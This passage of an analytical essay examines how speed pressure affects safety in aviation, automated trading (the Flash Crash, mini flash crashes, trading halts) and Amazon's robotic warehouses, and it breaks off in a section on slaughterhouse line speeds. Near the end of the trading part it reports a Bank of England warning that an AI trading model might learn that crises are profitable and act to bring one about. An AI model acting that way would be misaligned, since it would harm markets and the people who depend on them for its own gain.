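*'Hurry-up' Syndrome Identified as a Causal Factor In Aviation Safety Incidents* (McElhatton and Drew, 1993) examines the effects of haste using NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, to which pilots and controllers can report mistakes voluntarily, in confidence and without punishment. McElhatton and Drew searched for words such as "hurry" and "rush" and found 1,142 reports, about 3 percent of the full-length records. They analysed 125 of these, from airline and commuter flights with at least two pilots.

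In 63 percent of these incidents the error began during preparation for the flight, and in another 27 percent while the aircraft was taxiing out. Many of these errors had no visible effect until later, most often during take-off. McElhatton and Drew point out that preparation has no fixed order. A crew may have to deal with fuel, weather, paperwork and a late repair at about the same time, often while the pilots are in different places. Thirteen of the reports involved fuel errors, and 60 involved a deviation from regulations or from a controller's clearance.

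Most of the pressure was indirect. Gate agents and ground staff, who had their own schedules to keep, contributed to 31 of the incidents, and supervisors to only one. This resembles Rasmussen's account of the separate departments behind the Zeebrugge capsizing. Some crews delayed or ignored checklists, which may have been corner-cutting. But distraction contributed to 47 percent of the incidents, so many of the mistakes were probably unintentional.

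A crew at the gate can stop and start again if it accepts a delay, but it has far less time to intervene when the aircraft is near the ground. In Boeing's figures, landing takes up about 1 percent of a typical 90-minute flight but accounts for 35 percent of fatal accidents, while cruising takes up 57 percent and accounts for 10 percent. Fatal accidents are thus about 200 times as frequent per minute of landing as per minute of cruising. This difference reflects both the lack of time and the crew's heavier workload during landing. Errors made in haste at the gate can surface when the crew has much less time to correct them.

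The reports cannot show how much hurrying raises the failure rate per flight, because nobody counted the hurried flights that went well. If 3 percent of reports mention hurrying and crews hurried on 1 percent of flights, a hurried flight would be about three times as likely as other flights to produce a report. If crews hurried on 10 percent of flights, the same 3 percent would make hurried flights look safer than the rest. Pilots may also mention haste because it sounds better than carelessness, or leave it out because it is routine.

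Later work has added examples but not the denominator needed to calculate a failure rate. NASA's *Hurry-Up in the Cockpit* (2007) extends the finding to mechanics and controllers. NASA (2024) reproduces a first officer's report of a last-minute runway change that left the crew rushing to reprogram the approach. *Racing Against Time* (2025) again relies on case studies.

### Airline finances

Financial records do allow researchers to calculate rates. Low profits put pressure on costs rather than directly on speed, but Rasmussen expected cost pressure to push firms towards the safety boundary. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, tested the connection on 35 large American airlines between 1957 and 1986. In its simplest form, her model is

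expected accidents = departures × exp(*a* + *b* × operating margin + other factors)

The operating margin is profit before interest and tax as a share of revenue. The other factors include average flight length, the share of international flights and the year. Rose used the previous year's margin to explain accidents because the cost of an accident can lower the margin in the year it happens.

Rose estimated *b* at −0.97, so a rise of 7.6 percentage points in the margin would cut the accident rate by about 7 percent, from 3.42 to 3.17 per million departures. The standard error was 0.54, which puts the estimate just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The effect was larger and clearer when she compared each airline with its own long-run average. This makes it less likely that the effect arises only because some airlines have managers who are good at both profit and safety.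 In this comparison, the same rise in margin goes with about 19 percent fewer accidents at the smaller airlines, with no clear effect at the largest.

According to Brigham Young University, a study by its professor Peter Madsen found a different pattern. Among 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007, a period with 915 accidents, risk was highest when an airline was close to its profit target. An accident was 7 percent less likely for each 10 percent an airline was above or below the target. Madsen found the same pattern in 5,829 less serious incidents. Similarly, students in the word-making experiment were especially likely to overstate their scores when they had just missed a target.

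Both studies predict that a comfortably profitable airline becomes more dangerous as its profits fall towards the target. Rose's model predicts that an airline already far below the target is the most dangerous, while Madsen's predicts that it is relatively safe. The studies do not test the same thing, because they cover different airlines and decades and Madsen measured profits against each airline's own goal.

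In *Economic Pressures on Airlines' Safety Performance*, Stamolampros (2022) found that monthly accidents and incidents across the American industry increased with fuel prices, interest rates and stock market volatility. He used safety violations as a proxy for managers' decisions and employees' online reviews as a proxy for staff morale, and concluded that managers' decisions were the more likely explanation. These measures are crude, and much else in an industry changes along with economic conditions. One plausible mechanism he suggests is that an airline may carry less spare fuel when prices are high, which leaves its pilots fewer alternative routes.

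Competition, which is closer to speed pressure, increased after the United States deregulated its airlines in 1978. Rose found no increase in accident risk afterwards, although researchers using later data have disagreed about the trend. The financial studies are better evidence that pressure affects safety at particular airlines than that it made flying more dangerous overall.

### Controllers' workload

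Accident records contain little information about overworked air traffic controllers. Rose cites research by Oster and Zorn in which air traffic control was a primary factor in less than 5 percent of major jet accidents from 1970 to 1986. Even if a heavier workload had doubled the number of accidents in that category, total accidents would have risen by less than 5 percent, an increase that is difficult to detect among rare events.

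The 1981 air traffic controllers' strike was a harsher test because the American government dismissed more than 11,000 strikers. Rose found no increase in accident risk afterward, but the government also restricted traffic at busy airports, so the remaining controllers' workload rose less than it would have from the dismissals alone.

Quiet periods may also be risky if controllers lose attention when they have few aircraft to watch. The gauge-monitoring experiments offer little support for this, because people became complacent only when they had other tasks as well. Comparing the risk in light and heavy traffic requires data on hours and aircraft handled as well as error counts, because heavy traffic can bring more errors per hour but fewer per aircraft.

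### The institutions around the aircraft

Airlines introduced automation into an industry that already had strict controls. A regulator must certify each new design before airlines can carry passengers in it. American and European guidance for large aircraft expects a catastrophic failure of any one kind to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. By the 3/*p* rule, a manufacturer would need three billion hours without such a failure to demonstrate this. All the jets in Boeing's statistics have flown 1.97 billion hours since 1959. Manufacturers therefore cannot rely on test flights and have to argue from the design. They usually do this by combining backup systems whose separate failure rates they can measure, but the argument fails if the backups share a defect.

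International rules also require governments to investigate accidents, but IATA found that they had completed only 63 percent of reports on accidents from 2019 to 2023 as required. The share was 19 percent in Africa, which also has the highest accident rate. Over the past five years, African airlines had 5.37 jet accidents per million flights, while airlines in North Asia had 0.14. Manufacturers sell the same models in both regions, so automation alone does not make flying safe. Investigation cannot fully explain the differences between regions either, because Russia and its neighbours completed 81 percent of their reports and North Asia only 67 percent, yet North Asia's accident rate was far lower. Another possible explanation, raised by Herrera and Vasigh (2009) in *A Basic Analysis Of Aging Aircraft, Region Of The World, And Accidents*, is that airlines increasingly fly aircraft beyond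 their designed economic life.

Confidential reporting can reveal a problem before it causes an accident, but only if staff trust it. CHIRP's *ATAB Edition 155* (2025), a bulletin from Britain's confidential reporting programme, lists tiring rosters as one of the most common subjects of recent aviation reports. Many who wrote in felt that their airline's culture discouraged them from reporting fatigue internally, and many believed that the airline would in practice punish them for calling in too tired to fly. Pressure on rosters can therefore increase fatigue while reducing reports of it.

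Slack in the schedule is the protection that speed pressure threatens most directly. Limits on working hours are supposed to provide some of it by keeping tired crews out of the cockpit, but they can also act as a deadline. McElhatton and Drew describe the collision of two 747s at Tenerife in 1977, which killed 583 people. The KLM crew were anxious to return to Amsterdam that evening without exceeding their permitted hours, and the captain urged them to hurry before the weather closed in again. The limit would have put much less pressure on them if the airline's schedule had left several hours to spare.

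## Market data from automated trading

An electronic exchange has no bottleneck comparable to an airport's runways, where aircraft must queue to land however much airlines want to save time. In automated trading, a program decides what to buy or sell and sends the order without waiting for a person to approve it. High-frequency traders are the firms whose programs do this fastest, and they mostly trade small amounts that they hold for a fraction of a second. Baxter and Cartlidge (2013), in *Flying by the seat of their pants*, say that a person takes 150 to 200 milliseconds to respond to a light or a sound, while the fastest trades take about 10 millionths of a second. A program could therefore make 15,000 trades before its supervisor reacted to the first.

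An exchange keeps an order book, a list of offers to buy and sell at stated prices. The gap between the best buying price and the best selling price is the spread, which is a cost to anyone who wants to trade immediately. A market is liquid if people can trade large amounts without moving the price much. A market order accepts whatever prices are in the book, so a large one can use up the best offers and then trade at much worse prices.

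### The Flash Crash

At 2:32 p.m. on 6 May 2010, in an already nervous American market, a fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The E-mini is a futures contract on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The company's program was designed to sell 9 percent of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. The official report by the two regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, starts with this sale. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) quotes the report at length.

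The program was set to sell nine contracts for every 100 traded, which made sense if heavy trading meant that many people wanted to buy. But high-frequency traders, who had bought some of the contracts, began passing them to one another, and these trades counted toward the total. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their holdings by only about 200, according to a passage of the report reproduced in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

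By 2:45:28, buyers were offering to take fewer than 1,050 contracts, under 1 percent of the number at the start of the day. An automatic safeguard then paused E-mini trading for five seconds, after which the price steadied and began to recover, but many individual shares and funds kept falling. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades were made at prices at least 60 percent away from their 2:40 levels. Accenture shares sold for one cent and Sotheby's shares for $100,000. By 3:08 most prices were back to normal.

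Nanex, a market data firm, disputes the regulators' emphasis on the fund company. It says the company's program waited for buyers to accept its price and never pushed the price down. Kirilenko and colleagues cite a study that found otherwise, reporting that half of the program's sell orders were market orders. Either way, the size of the sale cannot fully explain the fall in price. The program had sold only about 35,000 contracts when the price reached its low, and Nanex found that it did most of its selling during the recovery, when buyers had returned and the market could absorb the sales.

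Kirilenko and colleagues had records of every E-mini trade by more than 15,000 accounts, so they could check what the fast traders did. They classified the accounts by their behaviour on the three days before the crash, so that the crash would not affect who counted as a fast trader. They looked for accounts that bought and sold all day but ended it with almost no net position, and classed the 16 most active as high-frequency traders. On those three days, these accounts made up about 34 percent of trading volume.

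The high-frequency traders never held more than about 4,000 contracts combined, roughly a twentieth of what the fund company wanted to sell. On an ordinary day, they tend to buy just before the price rises and sell just before it falls, and the statistical relationship between their trading and the price was much the same during the crash. Slower market makers, firms that also earn the spread by buying and selling all day, changed their trading pattern as the price fell.

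This is good evidence that the fast traders did not start the crash. They may still have made it worse, because a habit that does little harm in a liquid market can do a lot when buyers are scarce. Shortly before the pause, they aggressively sold about 2,000 contracts, almost twice as many as buyers were still offering to take when the pause began. The 2011 draft of the paper concluded that their responses had exacerbated the crash, but the published version avoids causal claims because prices and trading affect each other. The fall lasted only 13 and a half minutes, so the statistical test could have missed a modest change in behaviour.

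The selling program followed its 9 percent rule and the fast traders kept their holdings small, as their owners intended, so this account does not require any program to have malfunctioned. The event is close to what Perrow calls a system accident, though the selling program's rule was also poorly designed because it ignored price.

### Counting very short crashes and spikes

A single crash doesn't show how often such events happen. In *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (2012), Johnson, Zhao and colleagues searched American share prices from 2006 to 2011 for smaller versions. They counted each time a price moved in the same direction at least ten times in a row, by more than 0.8 percent in total, in less than 1.5 seconds. They found 18,520 such events, an average of at least a dozen per trading day.

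Johnson and colleagues compared these durations with human reaction times. A chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds to realise that the king is in checkmate, and most people need about a second to notice a signal and act on it. The sizes of events longer than a second followed the same mathematical pattern as ordinary price changes over longer periods, but the pattern broke down when shorter events were included. They concluded that below about a second, machines trade with machines in a different kind of market.

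Johnson and colleagues use a model to explain why such a market might be unstable. Each trader watches the last *m* price movements and picks from a pool of 2ᵐ⁺¹ strategies. With *m* = 3 the pool holds only 16 strategies, so if there are 100 traders, about six share each one and act together. With *m* = 9 there are 1,024 strategies, and few traders share one. Programs competing on speed have to be simple, so their *m* is small. When traders crowd into few strategies, price swings grow in proportion to the number of traders. When they are spread over many, four times as many traders only double the swings. If this is right, speed pressure creates a common-cause failure by making the programs alike. But the price data do not identify who traded, and Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that other explanations are possible.

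Braun, Fiegen and colleagues (2017), in *Impact and Recovery Process of Mini Flash Crashes*, proposed single market orders as a cause of these crashes. They found 5,529 mini flash crashes in 2007 and 2008, and in almost 60 percent of them a single market order moved the best price by at least 0.5 percent. One order can run through a thin order book in milliseconds and appear in the data as many trades. A person could have sent that order with one click, so a human may cause a crash that is too fast for anyone to stop.

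The paper's data recorded times only to the nearest second, and a program can send a large order as easily as a person can. The first version of the paper said that most events were "not primarily due to" high-frequency trading. The version published in 2018 says only that most were not necessarily due to feedback between fast programs, which is as much as the evidence supports.

Golub, Keane and Poon (2012), in *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes*, attribute these events to American regulations that protect only the best price on each exchange. A trader can use an intermarket sweep order to take the best prices everywhere and then keep trading on one exchange, even if other exchanges have better prices further down their books. Such orders started 68 percent of the 5,140 events in the study. In October 2008, for example, shares in Goldman Sachs fell 1.6 percent in less than 400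 milliseconds and immediately recovered. Sweep orders accounted for 57 of the 58 trades during the drop. Johnson and colleagues had doubted that a faulty rule was responsible because spikes were as common as crashes, but this rule applies equally to buying and selling, so it could cause both.

The timing of the events also suggests that speed was not the only cause. Golub and colleagues chose four turbulent months, September to November 2008 and May 2010, which contained 28 percent of all the events from 2006 to 2011. If the events had been spread evenly, those months would have contained about 6 percent of them. The number of events fell in December 2008, even though trading technology did not slow down.

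*Ultrafast Extreme Events* (Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr, 2025) applied the same definition to 100 heavily traded shares in 2014 and 2021. Dividing its counts by the number of shares makes them roughly comparable with those of Braun and colleagues.

| Period | Shares | Events | Events per share per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007–2008 | 478 | 5,529 | 5.8 |
| 2014 | 100 | 526 | 5.3 |
| 2021 | 100 | 1,461 | 14.6 |
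| 2021 without 28 January | 100 | 969 | 9.7 |

On 28 January 2021, American Airlines stock alone had 444 events while small investors were driving up the prices of stocks that professionals had bet against. Excluding that day, the 2021 rate of events per stock per year was still nearly twice that of 2014. High-frequency traders' share of the market had peaked around 2008 and 2009, so the rate did not simply follow their share. The comparison between 2014 and 2021 is rough because the clocks and the choice of stocks differed. It also doesn't adjust for how often people traded. If they traded twice as often in 2021 as in 2014, the rate per trade hardly changed.

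Henrichs and colleagues found that spreads widened before the events, and that most events came just after the main trading session opened or closed, when order books are thin. They conclude that a lack of liquidity matters most and that the mix of traders does not. The first conclusion fits their data well, but the second is hard to establish without knowing who withdrew their offers.

It is also debatable how many of these events are failures. Braun and colleagues found that about a quarter had almost fully reversed after one trade, and these look like accidents. But about 30 percent had recovered less than a fifth of the price move after 100 trades, and some of those may have been sensible price changes that happened quickly.

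### When fast traders supply liquidity

Brogaard, Carrion and colleagues (2018), in *High frequency trading and extreme price movements*, examined who was buying and who was selling during the largest 0.1 percent of ten-second price changes. Because this definition fixes the share of extreme movements in advance, they couldn't use it to measure whether such movements had become more common, but it gave them a consistent set of stressful moments to study.

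On average, high-frequency traders supplied liquidity during sharp price movements, buying what others were rushing to sell. Brogaard and colleagues found little evidence that these traders caused the movements. However, they supplied liquidity on balance only when a single share moved sharply, and took more than they provided when several shares did so at the same time.

A likely reason is that a firm can buy one falling share and offset the risk by selling similar ones. If all of them are falling, every purchase adds to the same risk, and the firm soon holds as much as it is willing to, as the fast traders did in the E-mini. Simultaneous movements are not especially rare. In Braun and colleagues' data, 9 percent of the seconds with an extreme event had more than one, and six energy companies' shares crashed together in one second in December 2008. Turiel and Aste (2021) also found that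 large simultaneous crashes differ in kind from small ones. A bank that judged fast traders by how they behave when one share falls would overestimate how much they help in a crisis.

Desagre, Laly and colleagues (2019) reached a less favourable result. They studied 74 shares from 2008 to 2010 and looked at extreme price movements over intervals of 1.5 seconds instead of ten. In these shorter intervals, high-frequency traders made the movements significantly worse, and slower traders helped prices recover.

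Both findings may be right. Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-frequency traders in the E-mini bought when the price had risen in the previous few seconds, but tended to sell when it had risen about ten seconds earlier. Such traders would push a falling price further down at first and support it soon afterwards, so a study with a ten-second window would mostly detect the support.

### What happens when the speed changes

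Turbulent days attract fast trading, so researchers cannot separate the effects of the two using records of crashes. Changes in technology come closer to an experiment. In 2003 the New York Stock Exchange began to update its quoted prices automatically, phasing in the change a few companies at a time, which made it easier for programs to trade their shares. Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld reported in 2011 that spreads narrowed for large companies' shares. Gai, Yao and Ye studied later upgrades, made in 2010, that cut delays on the Nasdaq exchange by millionths of a second. Spreads and trading volume didn't change, but traders cancelled more orders for each one they completed, short-term volatility rose, and the amount on offer at the best prices fell.

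Rain provides a neater test because storms don't depend on share prices, so the disruption they cause is close to random. The fastest firms send prices between Chicago and New York by microwave, which is quicker than cable but unreliable in heavy rain. *Every Cloud Has a Silver Lining* (Shkilko and Sokolov, 2020) found that trading costs fell when bad weather interrupted these links. Offering liquidity became less risky because the microwave firms could no longer trade on old prices before slower firms had updated them. The interruptions removed some firms' speed advantage but left the market as a whole extremely fast, so the result is evidence about the effect of firms racing each other, not about the effect of the market's overall speed.

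A speed bump is a delay that an exchange adds on purpose, and its effect depends on who has to wait. In 2015 the Canadian exchange Alpha delayed incoming orders by one to three milliseconds but let some market makers' orders skip the delay. Chen, Foley, Goldstein and Ruf found that this protected the market makers on Alpha and raised trading costs across the whole market.

Baxter and Cartlidge describe a laboratory experiment in which people and programs traded together in an artificial market. When the programs reacted within 100 milliseconds, people and programs traded with each other less often than they would have in a fully mixed market. This separation was weaker when the experimenters slowed the programs to human speeds. A bug also made the programs trade at prices far from the sensible level, and nobody noticed until the researchers analysed the data afterwards, even though the market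 was very simple.

Apart from that bug, these studies measure spreads, volatility and liquidity rather than failures. A wide spread may be a reasonable response to uncertain news, and a volatile price may be correct. Average costs can also fall while rare losses grow. Suppose faster trading saves a fund one cent a share on 10 million shares a year, or $100,000. If the fund then sells 5,000 shares in a flash crash at 60 percent below their $40 value, it loses $120,000. The British government's Foresight project, which reviewed evidence from more than 20 countries in 2012, found that computer trading had reduced ordinary costs. It found no direct evidence that computer trading had increased volatility, but it did find that fast market makers tended to leave when conditions became uncertain.

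### Halts, price bands and limits on orders

The two main automatic safeguards on exchanges are price bands, which block trades outside a set range, and trading halts, which temporarily stop all trades. The E-mini safeguard combined the two by stopping trading for five seconds if a chain of automatic sales was about to push the price more than 6 index points, or roughly half a percent. During the pause, traders could add or withdraw orders, and an auction then set a new price.

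The E-mini began to recover straight after its five-second pause, while many shares without such a pause went on to trade at absurd prices. This is the best evidence that a halt can work, though it comes from one afternoon, and the E-mini normally attracts far more trading than most shares. Five seconds gives a person very little time to understand a crash, but it is long enough for programs and alert traders to place new orders.

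After the Flash Crash, American exchanges began halting trading in a large company's shares for five minutes if the price moved more than 10 percent in five minutes. These halts protect only against large crashes. The events that Golub and colleagues studied moved prices by 2.45 percent on average and took less than half a second, so most would not reach the limit and would be over before a halt could help.

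Halting trading in some securities can also disrupt trading in others. SEC staff counted 1,278 halts in 471 American shares and exchange-traded funds on 24 August 2015, and most of the halts were in the funds. Traders value such a fund by adding up the prices of the shares it owns. When some of those shares aren't trading, traders can't calculate the fund's value, so they offer worse prices for it or none at all. If only one exchange halts a share, traders can move to another exchange, so Foresight recommended coordinating halts across exchanges.

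An approaching trading halt may act as a deadline. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that halted trading for 15 minutes when its main share index moved 5 percent, and for the rest of the day when it moved 7 percent. On 7 January the index reached both limits within half an hour of the opening, and the authorities suspended the rule, which had been in force for four trading days. Many observers thought that investors had rushed to sell before a halt could prevent them from doing so. This evidence is only suggestive, because the market might have fallen anyway, but the episode resembles the effect of the working-hours limit on the KLM crew at Tenerife.

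Pre-trade limits act earlier, checking each order before it leaves the firm. A rejected order does no harm, so people have time to intervene, but the limits have to be strict. In May 2022 a trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell $58 million of shares and entered an order for $444 billion by mistake. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority found that the firm's controls blocked $255 billion of it. The remaining $189 billion went to a selling program, which sold $1.4 billion of shares across Europe before the trader cancelled the order. The trader had been able to dismiss a long list of warnings without reading them all. A limit that rejected any order above, say, $1 billion would have stopped this one, though it would occasionally delay a genuine order.

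If all other safeguards fail, exchanges can still intervene after the event by cancelling trades. In 2010 they cancelled trades more than 60 percent away from the earlier price, so someone who had sold at 61 percent below that price got the shares back, while someone who had sold at 59 percent below did not. Baxter and Cartlidge argue that such arbitrary cut-offs damage confidence. Traders who buy during a crash can't be sure that their purchases will stand, which gives them another reason to stay away when buyers are most needed.

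### Trading compared with aviation

Baxter and Cartlidge compare these arrangements with aviation's. Aviation adopts new equipment slowly because of testing and certification. One data link for aircraft, conceived in 1975, became compulsory for some European flights only in 2005. Trading firms typically introduced new programs every few weeks. The researchers therefore wanted either evidence of testing or formal certification before a program could trade.

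A firm can learn only a limited amount about a trading program that it uses for a short time. The program may complete millions of trades in a month, enough to measure its error rate under normal conditions very precisely. But dangerous conditions are rare no matter how many trades the program makes, and the firm may replace it before any occur. Simulations only partly solve this problem, because other programs in a real market respond to what the new one does.

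The two industries also differ in how they investigate accidents. Aviation investigators are independent of the regulator and have flight recorders. The SEC and CFTC took almost five months to report on a crash that lasted minutes. Until shortly before Baxter and Cartlidge wrote, the SEC also lacked detailed records of orders that traders had placed and then withdrawn. Withdrawn orders are central to most explanations of very short crashes.

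The comparison is limited because a trading firm that slows down alone loses trades to its rivals and makes the market hardly any safer, whereas an airline that keeps its aircraft further apart loses some capacity but makes everyone on board safer. Baxter and Cartlidge mention a proposal to require all firms to keep every order in the book for a minimum time. This would restore some slack, but market makers might offer worse prices if they could not withdraw orders when news arrived.

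### AI and recent cascades

Most of the programs in these studies followed fairly simple rules, but central banks now worry about firms using AI models instead. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that firms relying on similar models could take the same positions and sell at the same time. It also warned that a model might learn that crises are profitable and act to make one more likely. The first warning describes the same crowding problem as Johnson and colleagues, on a larger scale. Neither warning includes a measured failure rate. In a 2024 survey of British financial firms, the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority found that 75 percent already used AI, but only 2 percent of uses involved fully autonomous decisions. The survey covered all kinds of financial work, most of it much slower than trading.

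Automated trading can cause a cascade of sales without AI, as happened in cryptocurrency markets in October 2025. Many traders had borrowed to increase their bets. When the value of such a trader's holdings falls too far, the exchange's program closes the position automatically, and that sale lowers the price for the next borrower, a clear case of tight coupling. After President Trump threatened new tariffs on China on 10 October, exchanges closed positions worth more than $19 billion within a day, according to the data firm CoinGlass. CoinGlass said the true total was probably higher because Binance, the largest exchange, reported no more than one forced sale per second. This limit meant the data missed more sales when the cascade ran faster.

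## Injury and defect records from factories and warehouses

Unlike trading programs, many warehouse robots work with people who must keep pace with them. In Amazon's robotic warehouses, wheeled robots bring shelves of goods to a worker at a fixed station, who picks out what the customer ordered. This spares the worker long walks and some heavy lifting, but it also removes the rest that walking provided between items. Without the walks, the worker can handle far more items an hour, and managers can raise the quota to match.

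### Robots in Amazon's warehouses

Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran (2025), in *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory*, compared yearly injury records from 2016 to 2020 at 141 Amazon warehouses, some with robots and some without. The robotic warehouses had 40 percent fewer severe injuries, defined as those that caused workers to miss days of work, and 77 percent more non-severe ones.

Whether total injuries rose depends on what share of injuries at an ordinary warehouse are severe. If half are severe, 100 injuries at an ordinary warehouse correspond to 30 severe and about 89 non-severe injuries at a robotic one, a rise of 19 percent. The total falls only if more than about two-thirds of the ordinary warehouse's injuries are severe.

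The line between severe and non-severe injuries is partly administrative. A strained shoulder counts as severe if the worker stays at home and as non-severe if a manager finds the worker a lighter job. If robotic warehouses have more light jobs to offer, some injuries would move from severe to non-severe without anyone being safer. In the example, this could explain at most 20 of the 39 extra non-severe injuries.

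The comparison also assumes that the two groups of warehouses would have had similar injury rates without the robots, which may be wrong. If Amazon sends bulky goods mainly to warehouses without robots, for instance, those warehouses would have more serious back injuries even if robots had no effect on injuries.

Burtch and colleagues therefore ran a second test, which compared types of injury around Black Friday and Prime Day, Amazon's yearly sale, when every warehouse is busier. Sprains and strains rose more at robotic warehouses in the busiest periods, relative to other injuries. The researchers included injuries that owe less to repetition, such as cuts and fractures, because a larger rise in strains might only mean that the robotic warehouses took on more staff. For example, suppose strains rise by eight a week at robotic warehouses and by four at the others. If cuts and fractures rise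 by one more at the robotic warehouses than at the others, three of the four extra strains are left to explain.

This is the study's best evidence that pace causes some of the harm. Bulky goods cannot explain the result unless they matter more in a sale week, and the result doesn't depend on who stayed at home. However, it could partly reflect hiring if robotic warehouses rely more on new temporary staff at peak times, because these workers may strain muscles that are not used to the work.

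The injury records don't include each worker's pace. According to *Warehouse automation hasn't made workers safer*, an account of the study published by George Mason University, Greenwood's employer, the researchers also read thousands of online posts by Amazon workers. Those at robotic warehouses found the work less exhausting, but some reported pick rates two to three times as high. An investigation by the news organisation Reveal found a larger difference, with workers expected to pick about 100 items an hour at traditional warehouses and as many as 400 at robotic ones (Carrier Management, 2020).

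Dividing the change in injuries per worker by the change in pace gives the change in injuries per item.

| Injuries at robotic warehouses | Per worker | Per item, if pace doubled | Per item, if pace tripled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 40% fewer | 70% fewer | 80% fewer |
| Non-severe | 77% more | 12% fewer | 41% fewer |

So even minor injuries may have become less frequent per item picked, although workers were hurt more often. This calculation is rough because the pick rates come from posts and apply only to pickers, while the injury figures cover everyone in the building.

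### One company, several injury rates

Reports conflict on whether injury rates are higher at Amazon's robotic warehouses than at its other warehouses. Tech Brew's *Injury rates were reportedly 50% higher at Amazon's robotic warehouses* (2020) says that Reveal obtained internal records from more than 150 Amazon warehouses and found injury rates 50 percent higher at those with robots. OnLabor's *Amazon's Approach to Robotics Is Seriously Injuring Warehouse Workers* cites the Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of unions, which found 7.9 serious injuries per 100 workers at robotic facilities in 2019, more than 54 percent above the rate at the others. Amazon says that in 2022 its robotic sites had lower rates of both recordable injuries, which are broadly those needing more than first aid, and injuries that caused lost work time.

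Much of the disagreement comes from differing definitions of "serious". A copy of Reveal's investigation in the AI Incident Database defines serious injuries as those requiring days off or job restrictions, and the unions use a similar definition. Burtch and colleagues classify injuries that lead to restricted duties as non-severe, so a warehouse can have more "serious" injuries and fewer "severe" ones in the same year.

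| Source and period | Injuries counted | Robotic compared with other Amazon sites |
|---|---|---|
| Burtch and colleagues, 2016–2020 | Days off work | 40% lower |
| Burtch and colleagues, 2016–2020 | No days off work | 77% higher |
| Strategic Organizing Center, 2019 | Days off or restricted duties | 54% higher |
| Amazon, 2022 | Time lost from work | Lower |
| Amazon, 2022 | All recordable injuries | Lower |

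Different definitions don't fully explain the conflict between these figures. The percentages in Burtch's study would produce a 54 percent rise in serious injuries only if about a fifth of those injuries at non-robotic sites involved days off. They would produce a fall in all recordable injuries, as Amazon reports, only if more than two-thirds of recordable injuries there involved days off. These conditions can hardly both be true of the same warehouses in the same year. Either the robotic warehouses changed between 2019 and 2022, or the simpler comparisons also reflect differences between sites that are unrelated to robots. Amazon's claim is the hardest to assess because its statement contains no rates.

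Amazon told reporters that Reveal's numbers were inflated because it gives workers time to recuperate. It also argued that it records injuries so readily that comparisons with other firms are misleading (Fortune, 2019). These are reasonable objections to comparing Amazon with Walmart, but they do little to explain a gap between two groups of Amazon's own warehouses, unless the company applies its policies differently in each.

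The Senate HELP Committee's *The "Injury-Productivity Trade-off"* (2024) found that Amazon's warehouses recorded over 30 percent more injuries than the industry average in 2023, and that in each of seven years Amazon's workers were nearly twice as likely to be injured as workers at other firms' warehouses. The committee's majority staff wrote the report under Senator Bernie Sanders, a long-standing critic of Amazon. A year earlier, a spokesperson had told Fortune (2023) that Amazon was "slightly above the average in some areas and slightly below the average in others".

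The committee's two figures are consistent because the industry average includes Amazon. If Amazon's injury rate is 1.9 times that of the rest of the industry and it accounts for about half of the industry's work, its rate will be about 1.3 times the average. Amazon is large enough to raise the average substantially, so the comparison with other firms is more informative, though it still doesn't adjust for the kind of goods handled or how carefully each firm keeps its records.

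The committee's staff relied mainly on workers for evidence of why people were hurt. Nearly 500 workers told their stories, and 135 interviews followed. Amazon supplied 285 documents in 18 months. Workers who come forward are more likely than others to have had a bad experience, so their accounts can establish that something happened but not how often.

According to the Senate HELP Committee, Project Soteria was Amazon's first causal analysis of warehouse injuries. It recommended changes to time off and to discipline for slow work, which the company's leaders rejected. The committee also describes Project Elderwand, which calculated how fast workers could pick items without injuring their backs and found that they regularly exceeded that limit. Amazon did not adopt the limit. Amazon disputes the committee's report and says a second internal team reviewed Soteria's analysis and found it invalid.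 The committee says this team blamed the workers' "frailty". If Amazon published Soteria's analysis and the second team's review, outsiders could judge for themselves. These documents might settle more than another comparison of injury rates, because Amazon knows how fast each person works.

There is also some evidence of corner-cutting. In Marketplace's *Amazon automation could be making some warehouse jobs more dangerous* (2020), a Reveal reporter says that workers under quotas take safety shortcuts and get hurt. The Senate staff conclude that the speeds Amazon requires make its safety policies difficult to follow. Neither source counts the shortcuts, and an injury record doesn't show whether a worker who hurt their back had used the approved lifting method.

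### Industrial robots in factories

Outside warehouses, the evidence on robots is more favourable. In a 2022 study, Rania Gihleb and colleagues used injury records that American workplaces filed from 2005 to 2011 to compare local areas with different numbers of industrial robots per worker. An extra 1.34 robots per 1,000 workers, a typical difference between areas, was associated with 1.2 fewer injuries a year per 100 full-time workers. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from about 0.5 to 1.8 fewer, so chance is a poor explanation.

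It is less clear why injury rates fell. A robot that takes over welding protects the welder, but it may also put the welder out of a job, which lowers the injury rate because fewer people do dangerous work. In the same American areas, Gihleb and colleagues found more mental health problems and more deaths related to drugs and alcohol, which they attribute to pressure on jobs. Their German data followed the same individuals over time, so they are better evidence that robots made people's own jobs easier. According to the American Council on Science and Health's *Robots, and Our Physical and Mental Health*, exposure to robots in Germany was associated with a 5 percent lower risk of disability and 4 percent less highly physical work, and had no significant effect on mental burden.

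Social Europe's *Robots Boost Workplace Safety, But Only in High-tech and Well-protected Economies* reports that the safety benefit of robots varied across European countries. Finland was among the countries with the most recorded injuries, while deaths were most common in Hungary, Slovakia and other eastern economies. Deaths are hard to hide, but workers with little job security may not report minor injuries such as sprains. Comparisons of minor injuries between countries or firms therefore partly measure how safe workers feel about reporting them.

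The factory results are compatible with those from Amazon. A welding robot does an entire dangerous task, while Amazon's mobile robots replace the walking but leave the picking to a person. One would expect pace to cause more injuries where a machine brings work to a person than where it replaces them. But an average over whole areas cannot test this because it combines both kinds of job.

### Line speed and pieces per worker

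Slaughterhouses offer a more direct test, because someone sets the speed of the overhead chain that carries carcasses past the workers. The US Department of Agriculture funded two studies of whether faster lines harm workers.

The speed of the line is not the pace of the worker. If each carcass needs one person to do a given job, then

pieces per worker per minute = carcasses per minute ÷ number of workers sharing the job

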